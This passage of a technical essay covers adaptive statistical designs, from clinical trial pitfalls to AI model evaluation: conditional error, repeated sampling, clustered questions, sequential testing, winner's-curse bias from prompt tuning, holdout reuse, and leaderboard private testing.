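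Posch and Proschan list trials that changed their outcome measure or eligibility criteria for practical reasons. A trial of the osteoporosis drug raloxifene in heart disease originally counted non-fatal heart attacks and coronary deaths. These events were rarer than expected, so the investigators added acute coronary syndromes, a broader group of heart emergencies. A reduction in the broader outcome could come entirely from the added events. In ALLHAT, a trial of blood pressure drugs, investigators began to accept smoking as a qualifying risk factor because recruitment was slow. After such a change, rejecting the null hypothesis using data from both stages may reflect a benefit in only one of the two populations.

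Even changing the analysis can change the hypothesis. Investigators in a cancer trial might adjust the survival comparison for recurrence because it predicts death well. This adjustment removes any survival benefit that comes from preventing recurrence. *Surrogate-powered Causal Inference with Censored Outcomes* explains that the result is then closer to the treatment's direct effect than to its total effect on survival.

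### Conduct after the interim look

The measurements themselves may also become unreliable if doctors learn or guess how the trial is going. Magirr and colleagues warn that news of a larger sample size suggests a promising result and may change how staff treat, manage and assess patients.

A small bias in how staff rate patients after the interim analysis can greatly increase the chance of a false rejection. Suppose that after the interim score of 1.2 the investigators plan for 400 new patients, and that the drug has no effect. Staff now expect it to work, and they rate drug patients 0.1 standard deviations too high. This adds 1.0 to the expected score of the new patients and raises the chance of a false rejection from 0.058 to 0.28. With only 100 new patients, it would rise to 0.14. Adding patients makes the problem worse because the bias stays constant while the random variation in the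 average rating shrinks. Double blinding prevents this bias if nobody can tell the treatments apart, but side effects often reveal which patients are taking the drug.

A published formula for the sample size can reveal the interim result exactly. If the protocol sets conditional power at 80 per cent under the observed benefit, anyone who hears that the 200-patient trial will enrol 405 new patients can work out that the interim score was 1.2. Regulators therefore want as few people as possible to know about the change. In draft guidance from 2010, the FDA stressed that sponsors should shield investigators from knowledge of the change, and trials that unblind interim data normally leave the task to an independent committee. The drawback is that the people who know most about running the trial can't take part in a decision based on its results.

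According to Magirr and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency also requires the main analysis to be stratified by whether patients joined before or after the change. Stratifying means comparing the arms within each period and then combining the two comparisons. This accounts for shifts that affect both arms alike, such as sicker patients joining later, but it can't remove a bias in favour of the drug. Comparing the two periods is also unlikely to reveal such a bias. With 100 early and 400 later patients, the difference between the two estimated benefits has a standard error of about 0.22, so a bias of 0.1 would probably go undetected.

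### What a correct error rate leaves open

Even if every condition holds, the Type I error rate describes only what happens when the null hypothesis is true. It places no limit on how often a trial misses a drug that works. If the true benefit is 0.24 standard deviations, the original 200-patient plan misses it about 60 per cent of the time. After a poor start, the conditional error method makes success harder still. With an interim score of −0.5, the new patients need a score of 3.27, and 80 per cent power at the planned benefit of 0.4 would take 423 of them, against 196 in a fresh trial. (The fresh trial would bring its own 2.5 per cent chance of a false positive, which is why investigators can't simply start again without saying so.)

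The error rate also differs from the probability that a positive result is wrong. Suppose one in ten drugs that reach this trial has a benefit of 0.4 and the rest have none. Among 1,000 such trials, about 81 detect a drug that works and about 23 give a false positive, so more than a fifth of the positive results are wrong. That share is higher if fewer of the drugs work.

A significant result can also concern an outcome that matters little to patients. Posch and Proschan describe a crossover trial, in which each patient tries both the drug and the placebo, where 80 per cent of patients score the same on both. The usual tests leave these patients out, so investigators may want to enrol more patients to replace them. With enough extra patients, the trial may well produce a significant result for a drug that makes no difference to most people. Posch and Proschan argue that the trial has probably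 already answered its question without them.

The patients in a trial may also differ from those who will later receive the treatment. A trial of lung surgery for severe emphysema stopped enrolling people with very poor lung function after an interim analysis showed that the operation was killing too many of them. A positive result in the remaining patients, however small its p-value, would not have justified operating on the excluded group.

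## Adding questions or samples to an AI evaluation

Several problems that break the guarantee in trials don't arise when a developer compares two finished language models. A model answers a question in minutes, so the developer has every first-stage score before the second stage begins. If nobody changes the models' parameters or settings during the evaluation, and each question starts a new session, one answer can't affect the next. The conditional error method then applies, with questions in place of patients.

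### New questions for two frozen models

Suppose a developer wants to show that model B is better than model A across a large pool of questions. Both models answer the same questions, and a grader gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The developer works with the paired difference

D = B's score − A's score on the same question

The null hypothesis is that D averages zero or less over the pool. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, points out that a test makes sense only if the questions are a sample from some larger population. If only these questions matter, the gap between the two scores can be observed directly and needs no test.

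Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes that shared difficulty. Across 40 pairs of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, Kotawala found that a paired test typically needed less than half the number of questions given by a standard formula for independent samples.

The procedure has the same five steps as in a trial.

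1. Before the first question, the developer fixes the two models, the prompt, the grader, the question pool, the significance level α and a planned total of N questions.
2. Both models answer n₁ questions drawn at random from the pool. The interim score z₁ is the average of D divided by its standard error, s/√n₁, where s is the standard deviation of D.
3. The developer computes the conditional error A from the z-test formula, with t = n₁/N.
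4. The developer chooses n₂, draws that many new questions at random from the same pool, and settles the test before either model answers them.
5. The developer tests the new questions alone and rejects the null hypothesis if their p-value is A or less.

Suppose a developer plans to use 1,000 questions, with α = 0.025 and a look after 500. If D has a variance of 0.21, the standard error at the look is 0.0205. A lead of 2.5 percentage points for B then gives an interim score of 1.22 and a conditional error of 0.060, so the score on the new questions must be at least 1.552. If B's true lead is 2.5 points, the developer needs about 1,930 new questions for 80 per cent conditional power. With 2,000, the developer can reject the null hypothesis if B leads by at least 1.6 points on the new questions alone.

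The second-stage p-value meets the condition for validity because the new questions are drawn independently from the pool, whatever the results on the first 500. With hundreds of questions, the normal approximation is close. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, the developer can also compute an exact p-value by setting aside the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each remaining question, would land heads at least as many times as B wins.

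If the result is not significant after the last planned question, no conditional error remains, just as in a trial. A developer who may want more questions should therefore plan a larger total or use e-values from the start.

Using common software to choose n₂ can also produce the wrong number. In Kotawala's example, two models have accuracies of 65 and 60 per cent, and their scores have a correlation of 0.3. A paired two-sided test at the 0.05 level needs 1,028 questions for 80 per cent power. The widely used programs G\*Power and pwr (in R) return a figure for independent samples, and a user who multiplies it by one minus the correlation gets only 515.

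### More answers to the same questions

New questions may be scarce, while new answers are always available. Whether they can stand in for new questions depends on where the noise comes from. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits it into two parts. Data variance comes from the questions, because some favour one model and some the other. Prediction variance comes from the randomness in the models' answers. If each model answers each of n questions k times, the standard error of the average difference is

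√( (data variance + prediction variance / k) / n )

Suppose the data variance is 0.12 and the prediction variance is 0.09, which together make up the 0.21 in the example.

| Questions | Answers to each question, per model | Total answers, per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.0205 |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 0.0166 |
| 500 | no limit | no limit | 0.0155 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 0.0092 |

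Extra answers to the same questions shrink only the second part, so the standard error with 500 questions can never fall below 0.0155. Collecting the same total of 2,500 answers by adding new questions instead lowers it to 0.0092.

The larger danger is treating the extra answers as a second stage. Suppose the two models are equally good over the whole pool, and B leads by 2.5 points on the first 500 questions by chance. On average, about 1.4 points of that lead come from which questions the developer happened to draw, and that part will remain when the models answer the same questions again. If the developer collects four more answers to each question and tests them as though they came from 2,000 new questions, the chance of a false rejection is about 45 per cent, above the 6 per cent that the conditional error allows. As the number of extra answers per question grows, that chance approaches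 92 per cent. If the developer instead averages the four answers and counts each question once, the chance is still 16 per cent, because the second stage reuses the questions that favoured B.

The extra answers are valid new evidence for testing a narrower null hypothesis, that B is no better than A on those 500 questions. In that test, only the prediction variance counts from the interim score onwards. Wang gives examples where the narrower claim is what matters, such as a driving theory test with published questions or a particular set of open research problems.

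Repeated answers can still be worth collecting within a valid design. Wang measured noise across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, and found that prediction variance, the variation in a model's answers to the same question, was usually the larger part of the noise in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with only 164 questions, Wang estimates that a typical pair of models must differ by about 8 points for a paired test to reach significance with one answer per question, and by 2 to 4 points once many answers have averaged out the prediction noise. In one comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from the models' randomness. With that ratio, five answers per task would cut the total standard error by 53 per cent, almost as much as the 55 per cent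 from five times as many tasks.

For a fixed number of answers, though, spreading them over as many questions as possible always gives the smallest standard error. Repeats make sense when a question costs much more than an answer. The best number of answers per question is then

k = √( (cost of a question / cost of an answer) · (prediction variance / data variance) )

If writing and checking a question costs 100 times as much as getting one answer from each model, then with the variances in the example it is best to collect about nine answers per question. *Position* (2025), which calls for evaluations grounded in a theory of capability, advises against repeated answers because their noise averages out as questions accumulate. This advice is sound for a large pool of questions but not for a set of 164 coding problems.

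A developer who wants repeats in the second stage should therefore draw new questions, ask each one k times, and treat each question's average as one observation.

### Questions that come in groups

Some benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage, image or computer program. A model that misreads a passage may get all of its questions wrong, so those questions provide less information than the same number of questions about different passages, and the unit of replication is the passage.

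Suppose the 2,000 new questions come from 400 passages with five questions each, and paired differences within a passage have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average is then 1 + 4 · 0.2 = 1.8 times what the developer would calculate for independent questions. Ignoring this correlation raises the chance of a false rejection from 0.060 to 0.124. The developer can avoid this by averaging D within each passage and testing the 400 averages. The passages must also be new, because further questions about a first-stage passage would make the two stages dependent, as would patients who belong to both stages of a trial.

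Grouping questions can change which gaps in a published ranking a benchmark is large enough to detect. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, and asked whether it had enough questions to detect, with 80 per cent power, gaps of the size shown between neighbours in the ranking. It had too few for four of the nine neighbouring pairs. When Kotawala treated the subjects as groups, it had too few for six, and two pairs that had looked comfortably separated needed more than three times as many questions.

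That correction is right if the 14 subjects are a sample of the subjects the claim covers. If the claim covers only these 14, the developer can draw questions from each in fixed proportions at both stages, so differences between subjects no longer add to the uncertainty.

### When the benchmark runs out

A trial can usually recruit more patients, but a benchmark has a fixed number of questions. What happens as those questions run out depends on whether the claim is about the benchmark itself or about a wider population of questions. Khosravi and Huo (2026) treat the two cases separately in *Rank Confidence Sequences*.

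If the claim is about the benchmark's own questions, the unanswered ones are not independent of the answered ones. Take a benchmark of 1,000 questions on which B is 12 correct answers behind A after 500. If the models tie over the whole benchmark, B must gain 12 on the remaining 500, an average lead of 2.4 points. An ordinary test of the second half against zero would count that lead as evidence for B, although it is exactly what the null hypothesis predicts. Khosravi and Huo correct for this by comparing each new question with the average that the remaining questions must have if the models tie:

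−(B's total lead so far) / (number of questions left)

If B were 12 ahead instead, the comparison value would be −2.4 points, and even a tie on the remaining questions would favour B. After the last question, the benchmark scores are known exactly, with no sampling error. The correction requires the evaluator to randomise the question order before starting. It also treats each model's score on each question as fixed, so the conclusion is about one recorded set of answers.

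If the claim is about a wider population of questions, some uncertainty remains even after the last question, and the correction does not apply. The developer needs new questions from the same source. Questions written later, perhaps to be harder, may come from a different population, and combining the stages then tests a joint null hypothesis about both populations. A safer approach is to have all the questions written together, shuffle them, and hold some back for a possible second stage.

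### A model, prompt or grader that changes

The two models must also stay unchanged between stages. A company may update a hosted model without changing its name, and the second stage would then test a different model. Developers can record the exact version and repeat some first-stage questions later to look for changes, though a small change would be hard to detect.

Changing the prompt can change what the questions measure. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats different wordings as interchangeable only if they keep the same task or scoring rubric, benchmark content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring mode. Correcting a typo would normally meet these conditions, but adding an instruction to reason step by step would change the level of reasoning and may help one model more than the other.

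Many evaluations use another language model as the grader, and some graders give higher scores than others. In *AuthTrace* (2026), two models graded the same 419 outputs, and one gave scores 10.5 points higher on average, although the ranking of the systems stayed the same. If the grader changes between stages but each stage uses one grader for both models, a shift that is equal for both cancels out in the paired difference. It does not cancel out if the developer scored model A on the whole pool months ago with the stricter grader and now grades only B's answers with the more lenient one. B would then appear to lead by about 10 points even if the models were equally good.

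### Choosing the next question from earlier answers

Many questions provide little information because both models get them right. A developer who has seen the first-stage results may want to concentrate on the others. Suppose 60 per cent of the pool is easy, with a variance of 0.04 for D, and 40 per cent is hard, with a variance of 0.49. The developer decides to draw 70 per cent of the new questions from the hard group.

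Without a correction, this can make one model appear to lead when the two are tied. If B is 3 points better on hard questions and 2 points worse on easy ones, the models tie over the pool, but B's expected lead on the new questions is 0.7 · 3 − 0.3 · 2 = 1.5 points. With 2,000 new questions and the bar of 1.552, the chance of a false rejection is about one in three.

The remedy is to multiply each difference by

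(group's share of the pool) / (probability of drawing from that group)

The weights are 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 for hard questions and 0.6/0.3 = 2 for easy ones. The weighted differences average zero when the models tie over the pool, so the developer can test them at level A as usual. If the average difference within each group is close to zero, the weighted differences have a variance of about 0.16, compared with 0.22 for questions drawn evenly, so the developer needs about 27 per cent fewer questions. The weighting works only if the developer knows the selection probabilities, sets them before seeing the new answers, and gives every part of the pool some chance of selection.

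Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, apply the idea to single questions. Their method estimates one model's accuracy on a fixed bank of N questions. It uses the results of older models to predict the chance p that the new model will answer each question correctly, then gives each question a selection probability q and updates both after every answer. Each answer contributes

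average of all the predictions + (score − p) / (N·q)

Suppose the predictions for a bank of 1,000 questions average 0.70, and the method draws a question with a predicted chance of a correct answer of p = 0.6 and a probability of being drawn of q = 0.002. The difference between the result and p is divided by 1,000 × 0.002 = 2, so a correct answer contributes 0.70 + 0.4/2 = 0.90 and a wrong one contributes 0.70 − 0.6/2 = 0.40. Averaged over all the questions the method might have drawn, the q's and the predictions cancel, which leaves the model's true accuracy on the bank. Bad predictions therefore make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

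The 95 per cent coverage of the accompanying confidence interval is an approximation for large samples, and the evaluator must choose the number of questions in advance. The method must also be able to draw the same question more than once, because improvised versions that never repeat a question can fall short of that coverage. Wu and colleagues tried a simple interval that is exact for any sample size, but with 1,200 answers it extended 1.57 either side of the estimate, which is useless because accuracy can only lie between 0 and 1.

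Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, replace the fixed number of questions with a confidence sequence, so the evaluator can stop at any time. A question with a very small selection probability q has a very large weight, so one surprising answer could wipe out the method's running product of e-values. To prevent that, the method has to make small bets on every question, which slows the accumulation of evidence. In their simulations, drawing questions at random with equal probability was often as good as the more elaborate rules.

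### One overall result or one for every subject

Developers often want to know more than which model is better overall. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) measured how many more questions the extra detail requires, using published results for two models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. One model led by about 10 points. When the evaluator used a single confidence sequence for the average over all subjects, and drew questions in proportions suited to that average, the median evaluation needed 305 questions to establish the lead. When the evaluator instead combined separate confidence sequences for each subject, the best designs needed about 24,000 to 30,000 questions.

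The gap is so large because each of the 57 sequences must become narrow using only its own questions, and must also meet a stricter error level. In a simplified case with J equally important groups, Hait shows that the number of questions needed rises at least J-fold. The comparison overstates the extra questions needed by someone who wants only the overall result from a stratified sample, since Hait notes that sharper methods exist for that purpose. The separate sequences are worth the extra questions if the developer must report every subject or may later change the subjects' weights.

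An intermediate choice needs far fewer questions. Hait defined three sets of subject weights in advance and tested whether the same model led under all of them. With more frequent interim looks and a one-sided test, this took a median of 285 questions, compared with 185 to 205 for a single set of weights.

Drawing more questions from the noisier subjects did not always help. In the MMLU data, it raised the median from 305 to 405 because the larger weights widened the confidence sequence. In a simulation with four groups, it lowered the median from 965 to 765.

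### How much sequential evaluation saves

Checking results repeatedly raises the error rate in AI evaluations, as it does in clinical trials. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally good models and checked the rankings 200 times. Two ordinary methods with a nominal error rate of 5 per cent produced at least one false statement in 30 and 51 per cent of runs, compared with 1.6 per cent for Khosravi and Huo's own method.

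Their method keeps a running e-value for every pair of models and reports only what the evidence so far supports. It may drop a model once that model's position is clear, but the order of the questions must not depend on the answers. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, also choose which models should answer each new question. They can skip a model for a while and bring it back if its position becomes uncertain again. They still draw the questions at random and choose the models before seeing any score on the new question, so the selection does not bias the comparison.

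*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a group sequential design with the same threshold at every interim look. The design assumes that the questions are independent, and the experiments do not correct for making many pairwise comparisons.

| Method | Guarantee | Test data | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arviv and colleagues | Type I error rate for one pair, over a preset number of looks | 206 vision-language models, about 14,400 examples | 80% of the examples for a score within ±2.5 points; usually at least 60% for pairs more than 2 points apart |
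| Khosravi and Huo | All statements about ranks correct at every look, with probability at least 1 − α | 395 language models, six benchmarks | About 94% of a full MMLU evaluation, to settle which models are in the top three |
| Kuang and Xia | Wrong answer with probability at most α, whenever the evaluation stops | Pools of 15 language models, six benchmarks | 35–38% fewer answers than Khosravi and Huo's method to find the top five; 46–68% fewer to decide whether one given model belongs there |
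| Wu and colleagues | Approximate 95% interval for one model's accuracy, at a preset number of questions | About 2,200 language models, banks of 12,000 and 9,500 questions | Up to 5 times fewer questions than uniform sampling for an equally narrow interval |
| Hsu and Shekhar | Interval for one model's accuracy that is valid at every look | Simulated models, 500 questions | No consistent saving over uniform sampling |

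These savings are not comparable, because each is measured against a different baseline. The fivefold saving also depends on having plentiful results from older models. On a benchmark without such results, using Wu and colleagues' method was equivalent to drawing at most 1.32 times as many questions uniformly. Khosravi and Huo's 94 per cent saving comes mostly from models that are far below the top three and drop out early. For the twenty highest-scoring models alone, the saving was 69 per cent.

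How close the models are in score matters more than the choice of method. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that close models may need almost all the questions. Arviv and colleagues found that pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full set. With the variance of 0.21 from the example, detecting a true lead of half a point with 80 per cent power takes about 66,000 questions, more than five times as many as MMLU-Pro contains.

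## Using one benchmark both to choose a model and to report its score

A developer comparing two frozen models can use new questions as a valid second stage. But developers often try several prompts, checkpoints or settings on one benchmark, keep whichever scores highest, and report that score. Part of the score comes from luck on those particular questions, and running the winner on them again would repeat much of that luck.

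### How much luck adds

Suppose k equally good candidates answer the same n questions. On average, the highest score exceeds the true accuracy by about

m_k · σ / √n

where m_k is the average value of the largest of k independent standard normal draws, and σ² is the part of the variance per question that the candidates do not share. An easy set of questions raises every candidate's score, so shared variance has little effect on which one wins.

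Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, using 500 questions of mixed difficulty and a true accuracy of about 60 per cent. In their set-up, σ is about 0.43. The table gives the winner's average excess in percentage points.

| Equally good candidates | Formula, 500 questions | Simulation, 500 questions | Formula, 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
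| 3 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.2 |

In a related simulation with 50 equally accurate candidates, an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval around the winner's score contained its true accuracy only 49 per cent of the time.

Comparisons between systems become unfair too, because a team that tries more candidates has more chances of getting a high score by luck. Zhang and colleagues compared two equally good systems by their best scores. The first system won 48 per cent of the time when each team tried three candidates, and 94 per cent of the time when its team tried 50 and the other still tried three.

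The same thing happens in a significance test. Suppose a developer writes ten new prompts that are all exactly as good as the current one, and tests the best-scoring one against it at the 0.025 level. If the scores have equal and independent noise, the test has about a 14 per cent chance of wrongly finding the new prompt better. With 50 prompts, the chance is about 32 per cent. Dunnett's test corrects for this if the developer fixes the list of prompts before seeing any scores, but not if the developer writes each prompt in response to earlier scores, because nobody can list the prompts the developer would have written after different scores.

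Luck matters less when the candidates really differ. If their true accuracies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the noise in each score has standard deviation e, the winner's expected excess over its own true accuracy is

m_k · e² / √(e² + s²)

With 500 questions, e is about 1.9 points. If s is 4 points, the best of ten candidates scores 6.8 points above the group's average, and only 1.3 of those points are due to luck. Therefore, a late round of tuning in which the remaining candidates are nearly equal is more misleading than an early round that separates good ideas from bad.

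### Scoring the search instead of the winner

Zhang and colleagues argue that a developer who tunes a system should report how well the whole procedure of tuning and deploying performs on new data. They define this performance as the expected score, on a new question, of the candidate that a search with a given budget returns. The expectation is an average over the development questions the search might have received and over the search's random choices.

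Their method, SIREN, starts when the search has finished.

1. The developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a separate pool of questions that the search never used.
2. The developer splits the pool at random into two halves. Scores on one half determine a weight for each candidate, with higher scores earning more weight.
3. The other half supplies a weighted average of the candidates' scores.
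4. The developer repeats this with several random splits, ten in the main experiments, and averages the results.
5. A bootstrap, which gives the questions random weights 2,000 times, shows how much the estimate would vary with a different pool. It allows for each question's effect on the scores and on the choice of weights.

The weights change gradually because a rule that always picks the top candidate is unstable near a tie, where one or two questions can change the winner. In simulations, coverage of the 95 per cent intervals fell to 89.8 per cent with that rule but stayed between 93.7 and 96.0 per cent with gradual weights.

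The guarantee is approximate, improves as the pool grows, and takes the completed search as given. It covers the average performance of this weighting rule on this shortlist. This may differ from the original target, which is the performance of the full procedure. Zhang and colleagues checked the difference for one model by rerunning a search on five sets of development questions. The interval for the difference ran from −3.0 to +1.9 points, which is too wide to show that the two agree to within a point.

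The main experiments tested eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. A random search or DSPy, a program that optimises prompts, used 100 questions to produce the candidates, with budgets between 500,000 and 6.5 million tokens. The reporting pools held 1,251 mathematics questions and 1,101 law questions. In each of the 176 combinations, Zhang and colleagues asked whether the tuned system beat the default prompt. They judged these answers against a reference value for the weighting rule, which they computed from 100,000 random splits of the same pool.

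The winner's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference on average, depending on the subject and the type of search. In 109 combinations, it led to the same conclusion as the reference about whether tuning had helped, while SIREN's estimate did so in 167. For example, the model Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.5 per cent on mathematics with its default prompt. After a random search with a budget of 1.5 million tokens, the winning prompt scored 33.1 per cent, which suggests that tuning improved performance, but SIREN's estimate was 31.2 per cent, which suggests that tuning reduced it.

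Most of these reversals, however, come from the weighting rule rather than luck. Each candidate's weight is proportional to the exponential of its accuracy, so two candidates with accuracies of 40 and 30 per cent get weights of 52.5 and 47.5 per cent. The reference is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, and a developer who deploys only the best candidate can reasonably expect higher accuracy than the reference.

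Zhang and colleagues' reanalysis supports this reading. When they judged each method against the rule it represents, the winner's score was only 0.22 points too high on average, and both methods gave the right verdict in 165 combinations. The reanalysis can show that another sample of questions would often pick the same winner. But because it treats the observed scores as the candidates' true accuracies, it cannot detect luck already in those scores. The simulations are better evidence that reporting the winner's score is misleading, while the reanalysis suggests that the verdicts in these experiments were fairly stable.

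### Limiting what the benchmark reveals

In machine learning, a holdout is a set of examples that a developer keeps out of training and uses to check the result. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how misleading a reused holdout can be. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50 per cent accuracy on new data. An analyst kept the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which scored over 63 per cent on the holdout. Each attribute matched the holdout labels only slightly better than chance, by coincidence, but these small advantages added up when 500 attributes were combined.

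Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that sits between the analyst and the holdout. When the analyst submits a model, the program compares the model's average scores on the training set and the holdout. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the holdout. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget B. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The program also adds noise to the threshold, so that no single holdout example has much influence on the answers. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result. In another experiment, where 20 attributes were informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

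To keep all m answers within τ of the truth with probability 1 − β, the holdout needs a size of roughly

(ln(m/β) / τ²) · √B

multiplied by a large constant and smaller logarithmic terms. The number of queries hardly matters because it enters only through a logarithm. What uses up the holdout is the number of queries on which the analyst has overfitted the training set, since each of those returns information about the holdout. That number can grow at most about as fast as the square of the holdout's size, a limit that *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also points out when it proposes an alternative. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, cite a more general barrier. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient program can accurately answer many more than n² queries about n examples if each query may depend on earlier answers.

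The constants in the proof are a more immediate obstacle. For 100 answers within 5 points of the truth, with 95 per cent confidence and a budget of ten, the proof requires about 55 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use. They observed protection in an experiment with far less noise and 10,000 examples, but the proof does not guarantee it at that size.

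Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public competitions, where entrants submit models repeatedly and see their scores. It reports a new score only if the submission beats the entrant's previous best by more than a fixed step, and it rounds that score to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Entrants therefore can't learn from small fluctuations. With a step of 0.05, the score can improve only about 20 times however many models the entrant submits, which limits the number of different sequences of scores the entrant could see.

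After k submissions scored on n examples, the Ladder's error in the best score is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than order √(log k / n). The Ladder avoids the n² barrier because it guarantees an accurate value only for the best model so far. But this guarantee is weak for benchmarks of realistic size. With 1,000 submissions and the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, the error bound is about 15 points even with a well-chosen step. If the entrant had fixed all 1,000 models in advance, a standard bound would be about 2 points. The guarantee is weaker still if an entrant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples needed for a given error grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

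A simpler rule from Dwork and colleagues leads directly to a significance test. If the feedback could have taken K different forms, testing the next model at level α/K keeps the error rate at α, however the developer used the feedback. An exact score on 500 right-or-wrong questions has 501 possible values, so after seeing one such score, the developer would have to test the next model at 0.025/501, or about 0.00005. Pass-or-fail feedback allows a much less strict level. Suppose the developer gets up to 20 attempts, learns only whether each one passed, and must stop after the first pass. Every new attempt then follows the only possible history, an unbroken run of failures, so the developer can test each model at 0.025/20, or 0.00125, even when revising it after every failure.

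### Private testing on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A user submits a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4 and ten from Google. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models also compete on the leaderboard.

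To measure the effect of luck, they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap between the identical copies is unsurprising. With that margin, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 21 points too high on average.

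Singh and colleagues also simulated versions that differ in quality, but they report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Some of this gain is real, because private testing also helps a company find the version that voters like best. Nobody outside the companies and the Arena can tell how much without the private scores, which Singh and colleagues did not have. They recommend that the Arena publish every score and cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time. The Arena could also discard the votes from private testing and score the chosen version only on later votes.

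Training on Arena data causes a different distortion, which new votes would not remove. Companies whose models appear often in the Arena collect many of its users' prompts and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70 per cent increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. It brought little benefit on other tasks. A model trained this way is better at Arena prompts, so it would keep its lead on new prompts from the same users, but that lead would not show that it is more capable in general.

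Reusing a benchmark does not always distort its scores noticeably. Blum and Hardt examined the submissions to a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, and found little overfitting. The errors on the public leaderboard were generally no larger than chance would produce. But when they simulated an entrant who set out to exploit the same ordinary scoring method, the scores quickly became inaccurate. The result from one competition held before 2015 doesn't establish how much overfitting affects today's language model benchmarks, particularly when automated searches can try far more candidates than a person would.

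### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Main cost | Does it permit a conditional error calculation? |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions | Writing and checking them | Yes |
| Locked test set | Fewer questions for development, and full strength only once | Yes, at its first use |
| Noisy or restricted answers | A very large holdout, or a much stricter significance level | No |
| Selection-aware interval (SIREN) | A separate pool, with every shortlisted candidate tested on all of it | No |

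A locked test set consists of fresh questions that the developer sets aside at the start. Kaggle uses one for its final rankings. If the developer sets aside half of a 1,000-question benchmark, the scores used for development become about 40 per cent noisier, so the developer will pick the best candidate less often. Once the developer has changed the model in response to a score from the locked set, those questions are no longer fresh.

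Thresholdout and the Ladder limit how far a reported score can be from the true score, but neither gives a conditional error rate. SIREN gives an interval for one completed analysis. Its repeated splits all reuse the same pool, so they can't serve as independent stages.

With fresh questions, the developer can also carry over evidence from the search, provided the first-stage p-value is corrected for the number of candidates. Suppose that before any testing, the developer fixes ten new prompts and plans to test them all on 500 questions, test the best one on 500 more, and combine the two results using the inverse normal rule with equal weights. The best prompt beats the current one by 4.9 points on the first 500 questions, a z-score of 2.4. Using that z-score uncorrected would give a conditional error of 0.355, which is far too high. Multiplying its p-value of 0.0082 by ten gives 0.082, which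 corresponds to a z-score of 1.39 and a conditional error of 0.084.

If the prompt's true lead is 2.5 points and the paired differences have a variance of 0.21, the developer needs about 1,660 new questions for 80 per cent power at that level. A developer who ignored the search and tested at 0.025 would need about 2,640. If the developer wrote the prompts in response to earlier scores, multiplying by ten would not fully correct for the search, and the safe choice is to test at 0.025 on new questions alone.

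## Adding training runs and extending runs under way

Testing two finished models on new questions can show that one beats the other, but showing that its training recipe is better requires several training runs of each recipe. If the first few runs leave the answer unclear, a developer may decide to use more compute, either to train more models from new seeds or to train the existing models on more tokens. Only the additional models add units of replication.

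### New seeds as new units

Suppose a developer plans to train eight pairs of models, each with one model from recipe A and one from recipe B, using the same seed and token budget. The null hypothesis is that B wins a pair with probability at most one half, and a tie counts as a loss for B. The developer will reject it if B wins at least seven pairs. If every pair is a fair coin toss, the 256 possible sequences of wins and losses are equally likely, and 9 of them contain at least seven wins, so the Type I error rate is 9/256, or about 0.035.

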